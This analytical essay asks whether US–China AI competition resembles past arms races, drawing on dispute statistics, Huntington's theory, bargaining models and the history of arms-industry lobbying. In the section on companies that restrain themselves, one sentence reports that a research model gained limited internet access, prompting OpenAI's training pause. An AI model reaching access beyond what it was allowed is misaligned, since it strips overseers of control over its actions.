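The link between arms races and war among major powers seems to end with the Second World War. In *The Outcomes of Military Buildups*, Sample (2002) extended her analysis to all militarized disputes, including those involving minor powers. Over the whole period, mutual build-ups made escalation more likely between two major powers and between two minor ones, but not between a major power and a minor one. But after 1945, she found no pattern of escalation among major powers, and the patterns for the other two groups changed substantially. The United States and China are both major powers, so the most similar cases are the disputes between major powers after 1945, where the earlier link is absent.

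Recent work on military spending also finds no sign that it provokes wars. Benmelech and Monteiro (2025), in *Military Spending and War*, examined 161 countries over 75 years. They found no rise in the risk of conflict in the first few years after spending increased, and a small fall later. A 12 percent increase, the average yearly change, was associated with a 2 percent (not percentage point) reduction in the likelihood of conflict ten years later. Governments often spend more because they expect to fight, which should make spending look more dangerous than it is, so the lack of a short-run rise is more persuasive.

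Their results for pairs of states are less clear. Benmelech and Monteiro found no significant effect of two states' combined spending on direct conflict between them. Spending appeared to deter conflict only when they also counted indirect conflict, such as one state supporting the other's enemies, and that part of the data had just 61 conflicts. Combined spending is also a poor measure of an arms race, because the total can rise when only one state is arming. The study weakens the claim that build-ups generally lead to war, but doesn't show what happens when two rivals arm against each other.

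Nuclear weapons are the best-known explanation for the change after 1945, since they made war between major powers potentially suicidal. But leaders also remembered the Second World War, and both superpowers tolerated the borders it had left in Europe. If tolerance of existing borders kept the superpowers from fighting, the United States and China cannot count on the same protection, because China does not accept the status quo in Taiwan.

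### What decades without a war can prove

If every dispute between nuclear-armed major powers has the same chance, p, of becoming a war, the probability that n such disputes all end without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest value of p reasonably compatible with such a record, at the 95 percent confidence level, makes this probability 5 percent. That value is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

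The dispute records include dozens of cases between nuclear-armed major powers, most of them involving the United States and the Soviet Union. The exact number depends on how a researcher splits up disputes with several participants and on when each state counts as nuclear-armed. If there were 60 disputes, for illustration, the upper bound on the chance of escalation to war would be 5 percent. It would be 10 percent with 30 disputes and 3 percent with 100. Ruling out a 1 percent chance would take about 300 disputes without a war.

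A bound of 5 percent is not very reassuring. If the United States and China had one dispute a year, and each had a 5 percent chance of becoming a war, the chance of at least one war within ten years would be about 40 percent. Few people think the risk is near that high, but the absence of war so far is not enough to show that it is lower. Data on the United States and China alone would give an even weaker bound, about 15 percent if they had had 20 disputes since China acquired nuclear weapons.

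The calculation also counts every dispute equally. The Cuban missile crisis and a brief incident at sea each add one to n, so a long list of minor incidents makes the bound look tight while providing little evidence about how a serious crisis would end.

Most importantly, the number of wars is zero only because of how the sample is defined. American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953, in the only war between the two states. That war falls outside the sample because China did not test a nuclear weapon until 1964. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* says that no Cold War proxy conflict led to a war between great powers, and that Korea came closest. This is true of the United States and the Soviet Union, but the Correlates of War Project counts China as a major power from 1950. By that standard, the Korean War did grow into a war between great powers, the United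 States and China.

Soviet pilots also secretly fought American pilots over Korea after both countries had nuclear weapons. In 1969, Soviet and Chinese soldiers fought over an island in the Ussuri River, on their border, and dozens died. Both countries had nuclear weapons by then, but the death toll was too low for the clash to count as a war.

The 1999 Kargil war is also excluded, because neither India nor Pakistan is on the Correlates of War Project's list of major powers. The project does count the fighting as a war, and both countries had tested nuclear weapons the year before. If including all nuclear-armed states added 20 disputes to the original 60, there would be one war in 80 disputes. The upper bound would be about 6 percent, hardly different from before, but it would no longer be true that nuclear-armed states never go to war with each other.

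A record without wars might also reflect good crisis management rather than low danger. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* argues that it did in the Cold War, when governments could talk to each other, had hours to decide, and could keep some distance from the smaller states they supported. If AI weakens any of these conditions, disputes from before the change are a poor guide to disputes after it, however many the sample includes.

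### What rivalry and territory mean for the United States and China

Rivalry predicts war much better than competition alone. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* cites research finding that about 5 percent of pairs of states account for a disproportionate share of international conflict and war. Nioutsikos and colleagues describe two ways of identifying rivals. Some researchers look for frequent militarized disputes, while others ask whether decision-makers regard the other state as an enemy. The first method is easier to replicate, but it cannot explain why rivals have so many disputes, because it defines rivals by their disputes. The second can, though it relies more on the researcher's judgement. The United States and China fit the second definition fairly well, given how American officials talk about China and how much both armed forces plan for a war over Taiwan.

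Territorial dispute is the other condition from past races that applies to this one. Sample found that disputes over territory were much more likely to escalate than other disputes "under virtually all circumstances". The fighting at Kargil and on the Ussuri fits this finding, since both were territorial clashes between rivals. A war over Taiwan, which China claims as its own, would also fit, as would one over the reefs and waters of the South China Sea, where China's claims overlap with those of the Philippines and other neighbours.

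The fit is not perfect, because the United States claims none of this territory and would enter such a war to defend someone else. For example, Chinese ships have repeatedly confronted Philippine vessels near Second Thomas Shoal, and an attack on one of those vessels could bring in the United States under its defence treaty with the Philippines. A dispute between a major power and a minor one would then become a dispute between two major powers. Promises to defend allies have a mixed record. The political scientist Paul Huth studied 58 cases in which a great power had committed itself to defending an ally, and in 41 percent of them the adversary escalated anyway.

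Neither condition depends on AI. China would claim Taiwan and the US Navy would sail through the strait even if neither country had any AI companies, so this part of the statistical record applies whether or not their competition in AI is an arms race. The estimated effect of arms races does not transfer to AI spending. The estimate comes from data on military budgets and armies, mostly from before 1945, and may partly reflect the effect of rivalry.

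*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* replies that the historical record is "least reassuring" for a race inside a rivalry such as this one. That is correct about rivalry, but the studies found the additional danger in rivals whose armed forces were growing quickly at the same time, which is not currently true of the United States and China. Applying the finding to AI means assuming that progress in AI alarms governments as growing fleets and armies did. This could be true. Richardson saw military spending as only an imperfect measure of threat, and a government that believed its rival's AI would soon make its own forces useless might feel threatened regardless of military budgets. But nobody has tested that assumption with dispute data, and the paper describes the resulting increase in the risk of great-power war as "plausible but uncertain and possibly modest".

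## Races in numbers and races in quality

Most statistical studies of arms races measure growth in budgets or troop numbers, regardless of what the money buys. In *Arms Races* (1958), the political scientist Samuel Huntington thought that what states buy affects how a race ends. They can add more of the weapons they already have, which he called a quantitative race, or replace them with better ones, which he called a qualitative race. He argued that a quantitative race is more likely to end in war. The AI contest includes both kinds of competition, so his theory has to be applied to its parts separately.

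### Huntington's argument

In a race in numbers, each government has to keep moving money and people from civilian to military uses. It needs public support for the sacrifice, and usually gets it by stirring up hostility towards the rival. Eventually the costs and tensions of continuing may seem worse than the risk of war. Huntington's main example is the competition between the French and German armies before 1914. Germany added 25,000 men in 1880, citing military reforms abroad, and another 20,000 in 1890 after France had extended conscription.

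The strain can also lead to a settlement. Argentina and Chile expanded their forces for a decade while they quarrelled over their border. In 1901 Chile's president told an American diplomat that his country must either use its weapons or reduce them, and the next year the two governments agreed to limit their navies. Huntington therefore concluded that a race in numbers tends to reach a definite end, whether war, an agreement or victory for one side.

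He compared a race in numbers to a marathon and a race in quality to "a series of hundred yard dashes". Each new weapon makes the existing stock less valuable, which gives the weaker side a fresh start. In 1852 Britain had 73 sailing battleships and France had 45. France concentrated on steam, and by 1858 each navy had 29 steam battleships. France was then first to move to ironclads, and in May 1861 it had 15 built or under construction to Britain's seven. Britain was ahead again by 1866, with 19 ironclads to France's 13.

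Huntington gave two reasons why a lead in quality does not last. Scientists in different countries working on the same problem tend to solve it at about the same time. The Soviet Union tested a hydrogen bomb only ten months after the United States, by his count. New weapons also took years to get from design to mass production, so a rival could learn of them and start its own programme before they gave a decisive advantage. He thought the resulting equality made war less likely. A race in quality also puts less strain on the public, because the new weapons replace old ones. British naval spending fell from £12.8 million in 1859 to under £11 million in 1867, while ironclads were replacing wooden ships.

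Huntington thought any race is most dangerous near its start. A state that doubts it can keep up may attack before the balance shifts. If it does nothing and then scrambles to recover, as Britain and France did in the 1930s, its rival may go to war while still ahead. A race that gets past this stage without war settles into a pattern that both sides expect. Of the 13 races since 1840 on his list, the five that ended in war lasted about five years on average, and the four that petered out lasted about 20.

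### Problems with the theory

Huntington's thirteen races are a small sample, and one of them, between the United States and the Soviet Union, was still going on. When the Federation of American Scientists reprinted his essay in 1987, it added a classification of each race. Four of the six races purely in numbers had ended in war, compared with one of the six finished races that were at least partly in quality. Huntington would predict this gap, but chance alone would produce one at least as large in that direction about one time in eight. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because four of the five races that ended in war ended in the same one, the Second World War. Those four races all began in 1934, so their similar lengths are not independent evidence that races are most dangerous early on.

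The federation's commentary on the essay suggested why races in numbers might be correlated with war without causing it. Governments that expect to fight soon buy more of the weapons that already exist because they need them now, while governments that do not expect a war can fund research that may take decades to produce results. If this is right, persuading two hostile states to compete in quality would do little to keep them at peace.

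Many races combine competition in numbers with competition in quality. HMS *Dreadnought*, which Britain launched in 1906, had so many heavy guns that it made existing battleships obsolete. In 1908 Britain had 63 of the older battleships to Germany's 26, but it had authorised only 12 dreadnoughts to Germany's nine. The innovation had brought the two navies closer to equality, as Huntington's theory predicts, but it also started a new race in numbers. In 1909 the British government ordered four extra dreadnoughts because it wrongly suspected Germany of secretly building faster than it had announced.

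The same thing happened with nuclear weapons, according to Jennings's *The US/Soviet Arms Competition* (1974). Each major advance set off a race in numbers of the new weapon, which lasted until the next breakthrough. Jennings, an American colonel, found an intense race in numbers from 1949 to 1953 and a moderate one from 1961 to 1968, after which the two countries competed more on quality. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the Soviet Union rose from 5 percent in 1954 to 34 percent in 1973. Jennings considered his results qualified support for Huntington, but the polls are weak evidence because the end of the Korean War would have improved opinion anyway. Raymond Aron disagreed with Huntington and saw the competition in quality as the main threat to coexistence between the superpowers.

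Equality may not calm a race either. Koubi (1998), in *Interstate Military Technological Races and Arms Control Agreements*, concluded that rival states tend to put more into developing weapons when they are level, and that both usually try harder when the follower catches up. New weapons also do not always save enough money by replacing old ones to cover their own cost. Koubi (1999), in *Military Technology Races*, noted that American spending on military research doubled between 1981 and 1987, while the whole defence budget also grew, by 38 percent.

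A more serious objection is that a breakthrough may give its owner a brief opportunity to attack. Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, modelled two states bargaining over something both want when only one of them has a new weapon. Let p₁ be the leader's chance of winning a war now, p₂ its chance once both have the weapon, and λ the chance that the follower gets it in any one period. Let c be the leader's cost of war and d the follower's, as shares of what is at stake, and let δ be how much the next period matters relative to this one. The leader attacks if

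[δ / (1 − δ)] × λ × [(p₁ − p₂) − (c + d)] > (1 − p₁) + c.

The second bracket on the left is the advantage the leader stands to lose, minus the total cost of war. If it is zero or negative, the leader never attacks, no matter how soon the follower will catch up. If it is positive, an attack becomes more attractive the faster the follower is catching up. Suppose the leader would win with 90 percent probability now and 50 percent later, war would cost each side 10 percent of the stake, and δ is 0.9. The leader then attacks if the follower has more than an 11 percent chance of catching up in each period. If war would instead cost each side 20 percent of the stake, the leader never attacks.

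Huntington found it reassuring that followers catch up quickly, because this restores equality. In Bas and Coe's model, it gives the leader a reason to attack before they catch up. These claims are compatible, since Huntington was mostly describing the balance after the follower has caught up. Bas and Coe apply their model to the Musket Wars in early nineteenth-century New Zealand, in which the first Maori tribes to obtain muskets attacked tribes that had none. They argue that the armed tribes expected to lose their advantage soon, as European traders reached other parts of the coast.

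The United States, by contrast, did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had atomic bombs. One possible explanation is that the losses from a war would have been too great. Bas and Coe suggest another, that American leaders thought they had more time. US intelligence expected a Soviet test by 1953 and considered one before 1951 very unlikely, but the first test came in 1949. Bas and Coe acknowledge that their model cannot show which explanation is correct.

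### Model releases

Competition over frontier models is mostly a race in quality, because each new model replaces the last and a company gains little from stockpiling old ones. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026) describes a "rubber-band dynamic" in which open models, which anyone can download, catch up with the best models within months. Huntington would expect this where knowledge spreads easily. He thought the great powers' weapons were so alike before the First World War partly because private firms sold them to any interested state, and many AI companies are similarly unselective about whom they supply.

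Huntington also argued that leads do not last because of the delay between design and mass production. This mostly does not apply to AI models, because a company that has trained a model can almost immediately run as many copies as its chips allow. An army still has to test the model and fit it into its equipment and training, which gives a rival some time to respond. But a model that could break into an enemy's networks would need much less of this preparation than a new battleship did.

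Faster research could also stop innovation from restoring equality. Suppose China follows the same path as the United States, six months behind. If AI doubles the speed of research in both countries, China stays six months behind, but the gap between what the two countries' models can do doubles. If only the United States speeds up, the lag in months grows too. Huntington's runners all return to the same starting line after each dash, but here winning one dash would make the winner faster in the next.

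Copying could still close the gap. Späth thinks the outcome depends on how well companies can protect their best models from others trying to replicate them cheaply. A company can make it harder for rivals to train on its best model's answers by keeping that model for its own research. A shortage of chips or slow experiments could also hold the leader back. Faster research is therefore a good reason to doubt that the follower will always catch up, but the leader may not pull away for good.

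Späth also describes the contest between the United States and China as "first-past-the-post", meaning that the winner takes the prize. This is hard to reconcile with gaps that close within months, unless the leader could use those months to gain a lasting advantage. Sarah Kreps argues in "Racing Toward Clarity", a paper for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), that speeding up AGI development could make the strategic balance more stable. In Bas and Coe's model, however, states have less reason to fight when they do not know what the next technology will do, because most new technologies only modestly affect the balance of power. Learning more about AGI would be calming if it turned out to have little military value, but could be dangerous if the value turned out to be large.

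It is also unclear whether the AI contest is past the early stage that worried Huntington. If it began in 2017, it has already lasted longer than most of the races on his list that ended in war. But he also wrote that when innovation is rapid, "arms races are always beginning, never ending". If races are most dangerous when they begin, the danger might return with each breakthrough. Huntington could reply that the early danger comes from one state's decision to challenge the balance of power, and that introducing a new weapon does not mean making that decision again. This is reasonable for an ordinary model release, but not for a breakthrough large enough to upset the balance of power by itself.

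### Chips, drones and adoption

Competition in chips and data centres is closer to a race in numbers, because a country with more of them can train and run more AI. The political danger Huntington associated with such races is mostly absent. Investors pay for much of the construction, so governments do not have to raise taxes or conscript anyone, and they have less need to turn the public against a rival. Investors can also stop funding it if profits disappoint. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, says the only constraints on the AI race are financial and physical.

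Huntington's other concern about races in numbers, that one side tends to establish a lasting superiority, applies better to chips. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2018) argues that modern weapons have become so complex that they are much harder to imitate than they used to be. Imperial Germany built a battleship comparable to the *Dreadnought*, while China struggled to match American stealth fighters. If the same is true of the most advanced chips and the machines that make them, China could stay behind for a long time even if its companies copy American AI models quickly. James Lewis, writing for CEPA, disagreed, arguing that a country can make up for weaker chips by combining more of them or improving its software.

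A lasting American lead in chips would not necessarily cause a war. According to Huntington, Britain outbuilt three naval challengers within a century, and each of them eventually gave up. He thought a state would accept losing a race if the loss did not damage its vital interests. Whether China would accept being behind in chips therefore depends on how much it thinks it needs them.

The competition in drones and autonomous weapons is a race in numbers built on advances in quality, as the dreadnought race was. Späth describes Ukrainian drones that use onboard cameras and AI to lock onto a target and attack it even if jamming cuts the link to the pilot. An army that has such a drone wants thousands of them, and more than 200 Ukrainian companies help make AI-powered drones. This kind of race should put less strain on the public than the race between the French and German armies did, because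 it needs factories more than conscripts.

Huntington thought that if a state in a race in quality stopped innovating and put its resources into building more of its existing weapons, it was probably planning to go to war soon. Chinese planners could see the Pentagon's recent drone request as this kind of warning sign, although Congress has so far offered only a small part of the money. The sign is not very reliable, because a government might also order many drones because a design finally works, or because the war in Ukraine has shown how quickly armies use them up.

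The spread of AI through the economy is neither kind of arms race. Lewis points out that nobody talked about an "internet arms race" 25 years ago, although the internet changed a great deal. Huntington's theory helps explain why. In an arms race, each state must set its goals relative to the other's forces, but China's targets for AI adoption are the same whatever the United States does. Huntington warned that governments sometimes use absolute goals to hide relative ones, but a farm or hospital that adopts AI does not immediately make another country less safe. His reasons for expecting calm or danger concern weapons, so we can learn little about adoption from them.

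The classification also affects which limits on AI would make war less likely. Huntington favoured agreements that limit numbers, because they push states towards competing in quality, and he thought that banning new kinds of weapon could push them towards competing in numbers. By this reasoning, a cap on armed drones would be safer than a ban on better models. That conclusion assumes that innovation restores equality, so it would be much weaker if AI-assisted research let the leader widen its lead.

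### Latent, conventional and existential races

*AI and the Logic of Arms Racing* (2026), a University of Chicago thesis, divides arms races into three types. In a latent race, states compete for resources such as chips, computing power, industrial capacity and talent, which could later produce military power. In a conventional race, they compete in weapons they can deploy. In an existential race, they treat winning as necessary for the survival of the nation or regime. The thesis finds that US–China competition over AI fits all three types but is mainly latent.

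The thesis links latent races most closely to war. Conventional races have no typical outcome and can end in anything from escalation to stalemate, while existential races can encourage the two sides to cooperate. The thesis says that historical case studies support this, but the university has released only the abstract, which does not name the cases. Other scholars cannot yet check which races it counted as latent or how many of them ended in war. For now the typology is a useful hypothesis, but it is much weaker evidence than a published study would be.

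Huntington would not have called a latent race an arms race, because he thought arms races happen only when existing forces are central to a state's power. He also expected growing fear and public hostility to lead towards war, whereas, according to the thesis, a contest over survival can lead to cooperation. Both could happen, because fear of a disaster that would destroy both countries gives them a reason to cooperate, but fear of being conquered by the other does not.

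On resources, Huntington's history is closer to the thesis than his theory is. He wrote that European states in the eighteenth century competed for territory, which one state could often gain only at another's expense. Arms races gave them a way to become stronger without taking anything from a rival. This suggests that a latent race is more dangerous when it depends on a scarce resource that someone could seize or cut off. Advanced chips fit that description because most of them come from Taiwan, but talent and electricity do not fit it very well. Infrastructure can also be threatening in itself. At the first Hague peace conference, in 1899, Russia proposed a five-year halt to increases in military budgets. The Germans objected that Russia could still build railways to its western border, which would threaten Germany more than additional Russian soldiers would.

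The thesis also argues that calling the AI contest an arms race helps to create one. Rendall and colleagues similarly think China may feel compelled to race if the idea takes hold. This is plausible, but neither country's military spending has grown abnormally fast since talk of an AI race began. If the label has made the two countries more competitive, the effect is more likely to be in chip controls and support for AI companies.

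## Private firms as drivers of the race

In the 1930s many Americans blamed arms races and wars on the companies that profited from them, which critics called "merchants of death". They suspected that their country had fought the First World War to benefit shareholders. In 1934 Helmuth Engelbrecht, who taught at the University of Chicago, and the journalist Frank Hanighen set out the case in a bestseller, *Merchants of Death*. The book was milder than its title suggests, and an article of the same name in The American Conservative describes it as even-tempered. Engelbrecht and Hanighen thought that the war system had created the arms industry, not the reverse.

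In 1934 the US Senate set up a committee of inquiry under Gerald Nye, a Republican from North Dakota. Nye promised to show that war was "a matter of profit for the few", according to the Senate's history of the inquiry. The committee held 93 hearings and heard more than 200 witnesses between September 1934 and February 1936, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center.

The thesis combines four claims about arms companies: they exaggerate threats, they buy government policy, they sell to both sides, and they want war. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a company could exaggerate a threat to win orders and still hope for peace.

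### Exaggerating threats

The Nye Committee's *Report of the Special Committee on Investigation of the Munitions Industry* (1936) gives clear examples of companies spreading alarm. While Congress was considering a $617 million naval bill, the president of Bath Iron Works, a shipyard in Maine, asked a newspaper publisher to reprint a Japanese war-scare story, even though the paper that first ran it had already discredited its source. Before the Washington disarmament conference of 1922, an agent of the chemical company du Pont used a false name to write news stories suggesting that Britain and France were building huge poison-gas factories. At the time, chemical companies were campaigning for high tariffs on grounds of national defence.

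The best-known British case is weaker evidence than people once thought. Herbert Mulliner managed the Coventry Ordnance Works, which had built a plant for heavy guns but had too few orders to use it. From May 1906 he warned the Admiralty that Krupp, the German arms maker, was greatly expanding its gun works, and on 3 March 1909 he met the prime minister, Herbert Asquith. Later that month the government asked Parliament for four dreadnoughts and the option of four more, and it eventually ordered all eight. *Mulliner & The Big Navy Scare*, from Arming All Sides, a website critical of the arms trade, calls the affair a "cooked up conspiracy".

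The historian Matthew Seligmann went through the Admiralty's files and disagreed. His *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* shows that the Admiralty distrusted Mulliner because he stood to profit. A senior officer wrote on Mulliner's 1906 letter that confirmation "from an unprejudiced source is desirable". The navy already knew that Krupp was expanding, and the reports that alarmed it in 1908 and 1909 came mostly from its attaché in Berlin and from Trevor Dawson of Vickers. Vickers also stood to gain from new battleships, but Dawson was a former naval officer and the Admiralty trusted him.

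Much of what they reported was true. Germany had promised the contracts for two large warships about six months early. The Admiralty wrongly assumed that ships begun early would be finished early. It expected Germany to have 17 dreadnoughts, and possibly 21, by the spring of 1912, but Germany had ten. The belief that Mulliner caused the scare comes largely from Mulliner himself, who wrote to the newspapers after losing his job. In December 1909 the Gisborne Times (1909) reported his claim that ministers had accepted his conclusions.

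Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim (2026), in *When the Chips are Down*, look for similar behaviour in technology companies. They use advertisements, congressional testimony, white papers and submissions to government to trace the story of a race with China from 2017 onward, and relate it to what the companies wanted at the time. This method can show who used the argument and for what purpose, but not whether it changed anyone's mind. Liu summarises the work in Transformer, which Hashim edits.

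Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also funds the centre where Liu works. The foundation once gave OpenAI $30 million, has close links with Anthropic, and funded two of the research centres that Liu credits with shaping the Biden administration's thinking on AGI. Liu criticises people close to her own funder as well as its opponents, which is a sign of independence. But the foundation is not neutral about AI regulation, and readers should allow for that when Transformer discusses companies that oppose regulation.

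One of Liu's examples closely resembles the Mulliner affair. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officers of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars in public money so that his company could compete. One official later concluded that the warning was "just being used as a sales pitch". Mulliner had better evidence than Altman, since Krupp was in fact expanding.

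A claim by Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, is harder to assess. He told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. If he was comparing government budgets, he left out most American spending, which is private. *The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, puts federal spending on non-defence AI research at about $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025 and American private investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024. Three times the federal figure is about $9.9 billion, less than a tenth of the private investment.

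The British government could check what arms companies told it. When the Germans barred Dawson from a shipyard in Danzig, he walked out on the ice in front of it and saw the keel of a battleship. US officials can't inspect a Chinese AI laboratory that way, and much of the expertise they would need to judge its progress is at its American competitors.

### Buying policy

The Nye Committee found that almost all the American arms companies it investigated had at times paid what amounted to bribes to foreign officials or their friends. It also found lobbying at home. In 1927 three American shipyards had an agent at the Geneva naval conference, where an agreement would have cut their $54 million of cruiser orders. The conference failed, the agent claimed credit, and the shipyards kept paying him into 1929. But he had reason to exaggerate his influence, and Britain and the United States disagreed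 about cruisers strongly enough to wreck the conference without him.

Governments also used the companies. The US War Department encouraged arms exports, even if it meant giving away secrets, so that manufacturers would still be in business if another war came. *Armaments Firms, the State* describes growing collaboration between the British Admiralty and the large arms companies before 1914, and rejects the view that the state simply dominated its suppliers. Historians tend to take this part of the thesis more seriously than the rest. During the Cold War they often dismissed the Nye inquiry as a naive search for villains. Coulter argues in *The Senate Munitions Inquiry of the 1930s* that it was a wider study of how government departments, companies, unions and banks worked together.

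AI companies have mostly used the race with China to oppose regulation. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website which warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes how large parts of the industry fought the bill even though it was narrow. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, mainly on the grounds that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. It is unclear how much the warnings about China contributed to the veto.

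Transformer found that OpenAI's 2025 submission to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including in every policy proposal. OpenAI wanted faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI, and freedom to train models on copyrighted work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also notes that AI companies use the race to argue against copyright rules. The finished plan promoted data centres and government adoption but did not address copyright. The overlap could reflect successful lobbying, or an administration that already wanted to build and deregulate.

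Such arguments work partly because politicians want to hear them. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer it was an open secret in Washington that attaching the word China to anything would get it done. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the language of an arms race has led the United States to give up regulation at home. It quotes leading senators of both parties who said at a hearing in May 2025 that they wanted to beat China. At the same hearing, Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Technology companies used the same approach before the AI boom. In 2021 CCIA, a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, published a paper presenting antitrust bills as a threat to national security.

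Companies also supply many of the people who make policy. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, called for a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI. AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* argues that such bodies, which bring together government, the military and industry, turned a sporadic talking point into an established position. Under Trump, the White House recruited one AI adviser from Andreessen Horowitz and another from Scale AI. Biden's advisers had been closer to Anthropic's view of the contest. The two administrations listened to different companies and adopted different policies. The companies may have influenced those policies, or each president may just have chosen advisers who already agreed with him.

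The November 2026 midterm elections are a more direct test of how much political influence AI money can buy. Leading the Future, a political fund started by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz, raised over $100 million to back friendly candidates and oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta launched two funds of its own, while Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation. Transformer's post-election analysis, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that the industry's groups did poorly and the pro-safety groups did well. Democrats won so widely that the spending probably did not change the result for many of these candidates. Even so, the outcome is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI companies can buy whatever policy they like.

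### Selling to both sides

The Nye Committee had plenty of evidence that arms companies sold to rivals and used each sale to promote the next. In China, Boeing's agent sold ten planes to the government in Canton, which angered the rival government in Nanking. The agent was pleased and called the sale "quite a stimulant to the sale up here". An agent for Vickers sold Peru a huge quantity of arms and then boasted to the Peruvians that he would sell Chile twice as much. When machine guns were scarce, salesmen could push Bolivia into ordering by warning that Paraguay would otherwise get them.

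Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, is the closest equivalent, but its interest in the rivalry is the opposite of Boeing's. Boeing sold more planes when the Nanking government feared Canton, but American fear of China reduces Nvidia's sales because it leads to export restrictions. Nvidia wants to sell in China as well as the United States, calls export controls "misguided", and says that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Its Chinese customers want chips mainly for commercial purposes and would buy them even if the two governments were friendly, so Nvidia gains from calming the rivalry. Phenomenal World (2025) describes a wider shift, in which American technology companies looked abroad for growth and the consensus against selling key technology to rivals began to break down.

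Trade of this kind can still help a future enemy. The Nye Committee pointed out that German submarines built with Electric Boat's patents had sunk American ships in the First World War. Selling chips to China might therefore make war less likely but more dangerous for the United States if it happened.

Anthropic wants the opposite policy from Nvidia. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for tighter controls on chip exports to China and warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first. Tighter controls would also suit his company, which buys chips and competes with Chinese developers who need them. Arms makers competed for orders too, but they could all expect to sell more when countries feared each other more. AI companies, by contrast, disagree about whether the government should treat China as a customer or a threat, so no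 single policy serves the whole industry.

### Who would gain from war

Some arms salesmen welcomed instability, but the Nye Committee concluded that its evidence did not show that arms makers alone had started any war. One salesman told his company that "the unsettled condition in South America has been a great thing for me". After Peru and Chile resumed diplomatic relations, the vice-president of Electric Boat complained that the State Department's "pernicious activities" had slowed Peru's orders. The Capitol Visitor Center summarises the committee's findings as ample evidence of profits but little support for a conspiracy to draw the United States into the First World War. Grant's *Between Depression and Disarmament*, which draws on the archives of Vickers, Schneider-Creusot and Škoda, reaches a similar conclusion and calls the merchants of death a myth.

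Companies can add to the danger of war without wanting one, if they care more about a sale than about the risk. Electric Boat's president, Henry Carse, recognised that the weapons Peru wanted would not guarantee victory over its better-armed opponent and would tend to "bring conflict to a point", but the company sold them anyway.

AI companies have much more to lose from a war than he did. Most of their customers are businesses and consumers, and a war over Taiwan would cut off most of the world's supply of advanced chips. A few firms, such as the software company Palantir, depend more on military contracts, but even they could hardly replace those chips.

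A company can sell mostly to civilians and still behave badly. The Nye Committee noted that du Pont, General Electric and General Motors sold mostly civilian goods, yet du Pont was among the most active opponents of arms control. A company's behaviour depends on how its profits respond to international tension. Many AI companies can gain from moderate hostility to China, which helps them win contracts and avoid regulation, but would lose heavily from a war. A company that lobbies for its share of those benefits has little reason to consider how much its own campaign adds to the risk of war, since others would bear most of the harm.

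### Companies that hold back

The Nye Committee found no record of an arms company supporting any proposal to limit armaments. AI companies have already behaved differently. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let it use the company's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant mainly for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit, and Anthropic went to court. Anthropic had many other customers, so it could risk its government business in a way that an arms maker selling only to the government could not.

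One company's refusal doesn't necessarily restrain the state. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon almost immediately, and said the agreement contained similar limits. The government can also restrict a company's other business. On 12 June 2026 it placed Anthropic's two most capable models under export controls, but later lifted the controls. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2026) notes that this was the first time the United States had restricted exports of a frontier model itself rather than the chips it runs on.

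Companies have also restrained themselves. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, partly because research continues in the meantime.

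The pauses matter more as evidence of what the companies believe. A chief executive who thought a six-week delay would let China win would be unlikely to pause voluntarily, unless he thought pausing would protect his company's lead, for example by making its models harder to steal. A pause for any other reason suggests that he thinks the race is less close, or the technology more dangerous, than talk of winning at all costs implies.

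### Whether executives believe what they say

Some executives probably do believe that China is a serious threat. *Against racing to AGI* reports that Altman and Amodei think a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI first. Transformer also accepts that some people are true believers with legitimate concerns.

Seligmann judges whether people in the naval scare were sincere by what they risked for their beliefs. Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the navy, had made his name cutting public spending, and Asquith appointed him to be sceptical of the admirals. In 1909 McKenna went against his own record and risked his career to demand eight dreadnoughts. Seligmann reasonably concludes that McKenna believed the reports about Germany.

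Few AI executives have taken positions on China that go against their business interests. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg jogged around Tiananmen Square while trying to win the Chinese government's favour. Two years later, when the Senate was considering how to regulate Facebook, he warned that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind its Chinese competitors. In August 2026 he was still praising actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", as Rendall and colleagues note. Nvidia's and Anthropic's positions also suit their businesses. These executives may be sincere, since people often come to believe what is good for them, but their statements alone are weak evidence about China.

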